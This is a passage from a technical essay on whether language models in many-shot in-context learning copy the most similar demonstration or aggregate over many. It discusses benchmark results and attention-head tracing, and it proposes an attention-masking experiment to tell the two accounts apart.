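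Similarity may matter much less outside classification. On SAMSum, a chat summarisation task, Bertsch and colleagues found that scores kept rising up to at least 250 demonstrations, although BM25 selection helped little and sometimes did worse than random selection. Zou and colleagues also found that summarisation depends little on similar demonstrations. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports that semantic similarity is a poor predictor of which reasoning demonstrations are useful. More demonstrations can therefore help without including a close match, at least when the answer is a text rather than a label.

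### Is the model a nearest-neighbour classifier?

A *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the *k* training examples most like a new input and returns their most common label. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared the answers of three language models with those of this classifier and of logistic regression, which fits a boundary between the labels. The models and both classifiers received the same 1, 10, 20 or 30 examples, chosen by similarity to the test input, so the *k* neighbours were also the demonstrations in the prompt. On average, the models agreed slightly more with the nearest-neighbour classifier than with logistic regression.

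With more than one example, this result is at least as much evidence for voting as for retrieval. A separate program had already retrieved the examples in the prompt. The classifier received exactly those examples, so its answer was their most common label.

Agreement can't distinguish copying from voting here, as the accuracies show. On AG News, the classifier scored 85% with the single closest example and 88% with ten, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 84% and 88%, so the closest example and the majority must usually have had the same label. On SST-2 with ten examples, the classifier scored 72% and Llama scored 90%. Llama learned a good deal about sentiment in training, and using that knowledge is neither retrieving from the prompt nor aggregating its examples.

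Copying also cannot explain every correct answer. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that a model that only copied labels from similar inputs would always fail when the right label was missing from the prompt. In practice, accuracy falls sharply but not to zero, so the remaining correct answers must come from another source, such as the meaning of the label's name.

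### When the prompt contains the test query

Bertsch and colleagues also tested the models on messages that already appeared in the prompt with their correct labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over Banking-77 and Clinic-150.

| Demonstrations | Llama-2 | Llama2-32k | Llama2-80k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| 50 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
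| 100 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| 250 | – | 98.9 | 97.9 |

For messages that aren't in the prompt, the original Llama-2 scores about 56% on Banking-77 with 100 random demonstrations and 61% on Clinic-150 with 145. Including an exact match in the prompt thus raises accuracy by around 40 points, so the models can evidently give one demonstration enough weight to decide the answer.

This rules out a vote in which all demonstrations count equally, but not one weighted by similarity, which would also follow an exact match that scored high enough. In a single head, a demonstration's attention score must be about 5.5 higher than those of 249 equally scored others to outweigh them combined. A word-for-word copy may well have such a lead, while an ordinary new message may have no demonstration with a lead near that size. In that case, the first row of the A, B and C example would describe the copying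 test, and the second row would describe normal use.

The other demonstrations seem to help even with copying. Llama2-32k got only 80% right when the prompt contained just the matching demonstration. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that more demonstrations make the task clearer. If so, even a task that is almost entirely retrieval depends partly on the rest of the prompt.

### What attention heads do at the query

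Head tracing can measure the query's attention directly, though so far it has been done in short prompts. Gao and Gao traced the roughly ninety heads in Qwen3-4B that copy matching labels. Their prompts use invented labels, such as "foo" for sentences about animals and "bar" for sentences about food, so the model can't guess a sentence's label from what the label means.

Replacing one sentence in a six-demonstration prompt with one from the other class lowered the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, by 2.87. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08. On these tasks, the model seems to use a demonstration's class and not how closely its sentence resembles the query. This is hard to reconcile with copying from the nearest example, unless the replaced sentence was seldom the nearest.

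In prompts with twelve demonstrations and two classes, the most selective heads put 60% to 80% of their attention on the six matching labels, an average of 10% to 13% each. These heads therefore pick out the right class, which looks like retrieval, and also collect the label from several members of that class, which is aggregation at the query.

But the attention these heads give to matching labels doesn't add up as simply as in the softmax example. Gao and Gao described each head with a softmax formula in which more matching labels receive more total attention. With constants taken from twelve-demonstration prompts, the formula predicted too much attention to the matching labels in eighteen-demonstration prompts. One head gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine, so the additional labels mostly shared a fixed amount of attention.

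If this also holds in prompts with a thousand demonstrations, extra examples of an intent would add little to that intent's total weight in such a head. Their benefit would have to come from closer matches or from a more reliable average over different wordings. Eighteen demonstrations in a few broad classes differ too much from Banking-77 to show which explanation, if either, is true.

The answer also combines the output of many heads. No head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2 directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. Disabling any one of the matching heads lowered the margin by at most 0.09, while disabling twenty lowered it by 0.74. Even if each head copied from only one demonstration, the model would still be aggregating as long as different heads copied from different demonstrations.

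*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found a similar split on film reviews, with some heads attending broadly to the demonstrations' labels and others mostly to the words of the test query. No published study appears to trace heads in prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, the setting where the dispute about retrieval began.

### A test that would separate the accounts

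The missing experiment would independently vary which demonstrations can attend to one another and which ones the test query can attend to.

1. Encode the same long prompt twice, once with full attention and once under the sink-and-local mask, and store the vectors.
2. For each test query, rank the demonstrations by similarity.
3. Let the query attend to all of them, to the five closest, to all except the five closest, or to five random ones from late in the prompt.
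4. Keep the stored vectors and positions unchanged, so that only the query's view differs.

The random demonstrations should come from late in the prompt because early demonstrations cannot contain information about later ones. The table shows the results expected if either retrieval or aggregation explained nearly all of the accuracy.

| The query can attend to | Retrieval in context | Aggregation at the query | Aggregation during encoding |
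|---|---|---|---|
| Five closest | Small loss with either encoding | Large loss with either encoding | Smaller loss after full attention than after masking |
| All except the five closest | Large loss with either encoding | Small loss with either encoding | Small loss after full attention |
| Five random, late | Large loss with either encoding | Large loss with either encoding | Smaller loss after full attention than after masking |

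Crossing the two factors matters most for testing whether aggregation happens during encoding. If full attention has spread information from the whole prompt into each late demonstration, a query that attends to only five random ones should still get some information about the rest. It should get less with the masked encoding. In the existing experiments, the query can attend to everything, and this access may compensate for the difference and make the two encodings look alike.

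Five is arbitrary, and a full experiment would raise the number gradually from one. It would also need a short neutral prefix that the query can always attend to. Without one, hiding the start of the prompt would remove the attention sink and lower accuracy for an unrelated reason. The sink block that Xiao and colleagues always keep would not work as this prefix because its 50 demonstrations can influence the answer.

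Another way to limit what the model sees is to select keys by attention score. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) describes a method that retrieves only the highest-scoring keys for each attention computation. This avoids relying on shared words, but different heads could then draw on different demonstrations, and the model might see hundreds in total. To test retrieval from a few demonstrations, all heads and layers would have to share one selection. That restriction may itself lower accuracy, as happened when Zhang and colleagues imposed a shared selection on all layers.

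Hiding demonstrations does not fully distinguish retrieval from aggregation, because the five closest often have the same label and can form a small vote. A further test could use only queries whose closest demonstration has one label while most of the next twenty have another. A model that copies would predict the closest demonstration's label, while one that votes would more often predict the majority label of the twenty. A stricter version would use Gao and Gao's method of exchanging stored values at label tokens to change the label of only the closest demonstration, in the heads that read it, and measure how much this changes the prediction.

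Copying and combining are easier to tell apart with numbers than with labels, because they usually give different answers. If the input 9 gives 20 and the input 12 gives 26, copying the nearest example predicts 20 for an input of 10, while fitting a straight line predicts 22. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts models with up to 49 pairs of numbers from a hidden function and compares their errors with those of two baselines. One returns the output of the nearest input, and the other is Gaussian-process regression, which estimates the function from all the pairs. Running such prompts under a block mask would show whether the model can still combine pairs it has read separately.

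The experiment also needs a task that a query with a narrow view is certain to fail. Xiao and colleagues mention estimating the percentage of positive reviews in a set, which requires information from all of them. If a query that could see only five reviews from the masked encoding gave as good an estimate as one that could see the whole set, the limit on the query's view would not be working.
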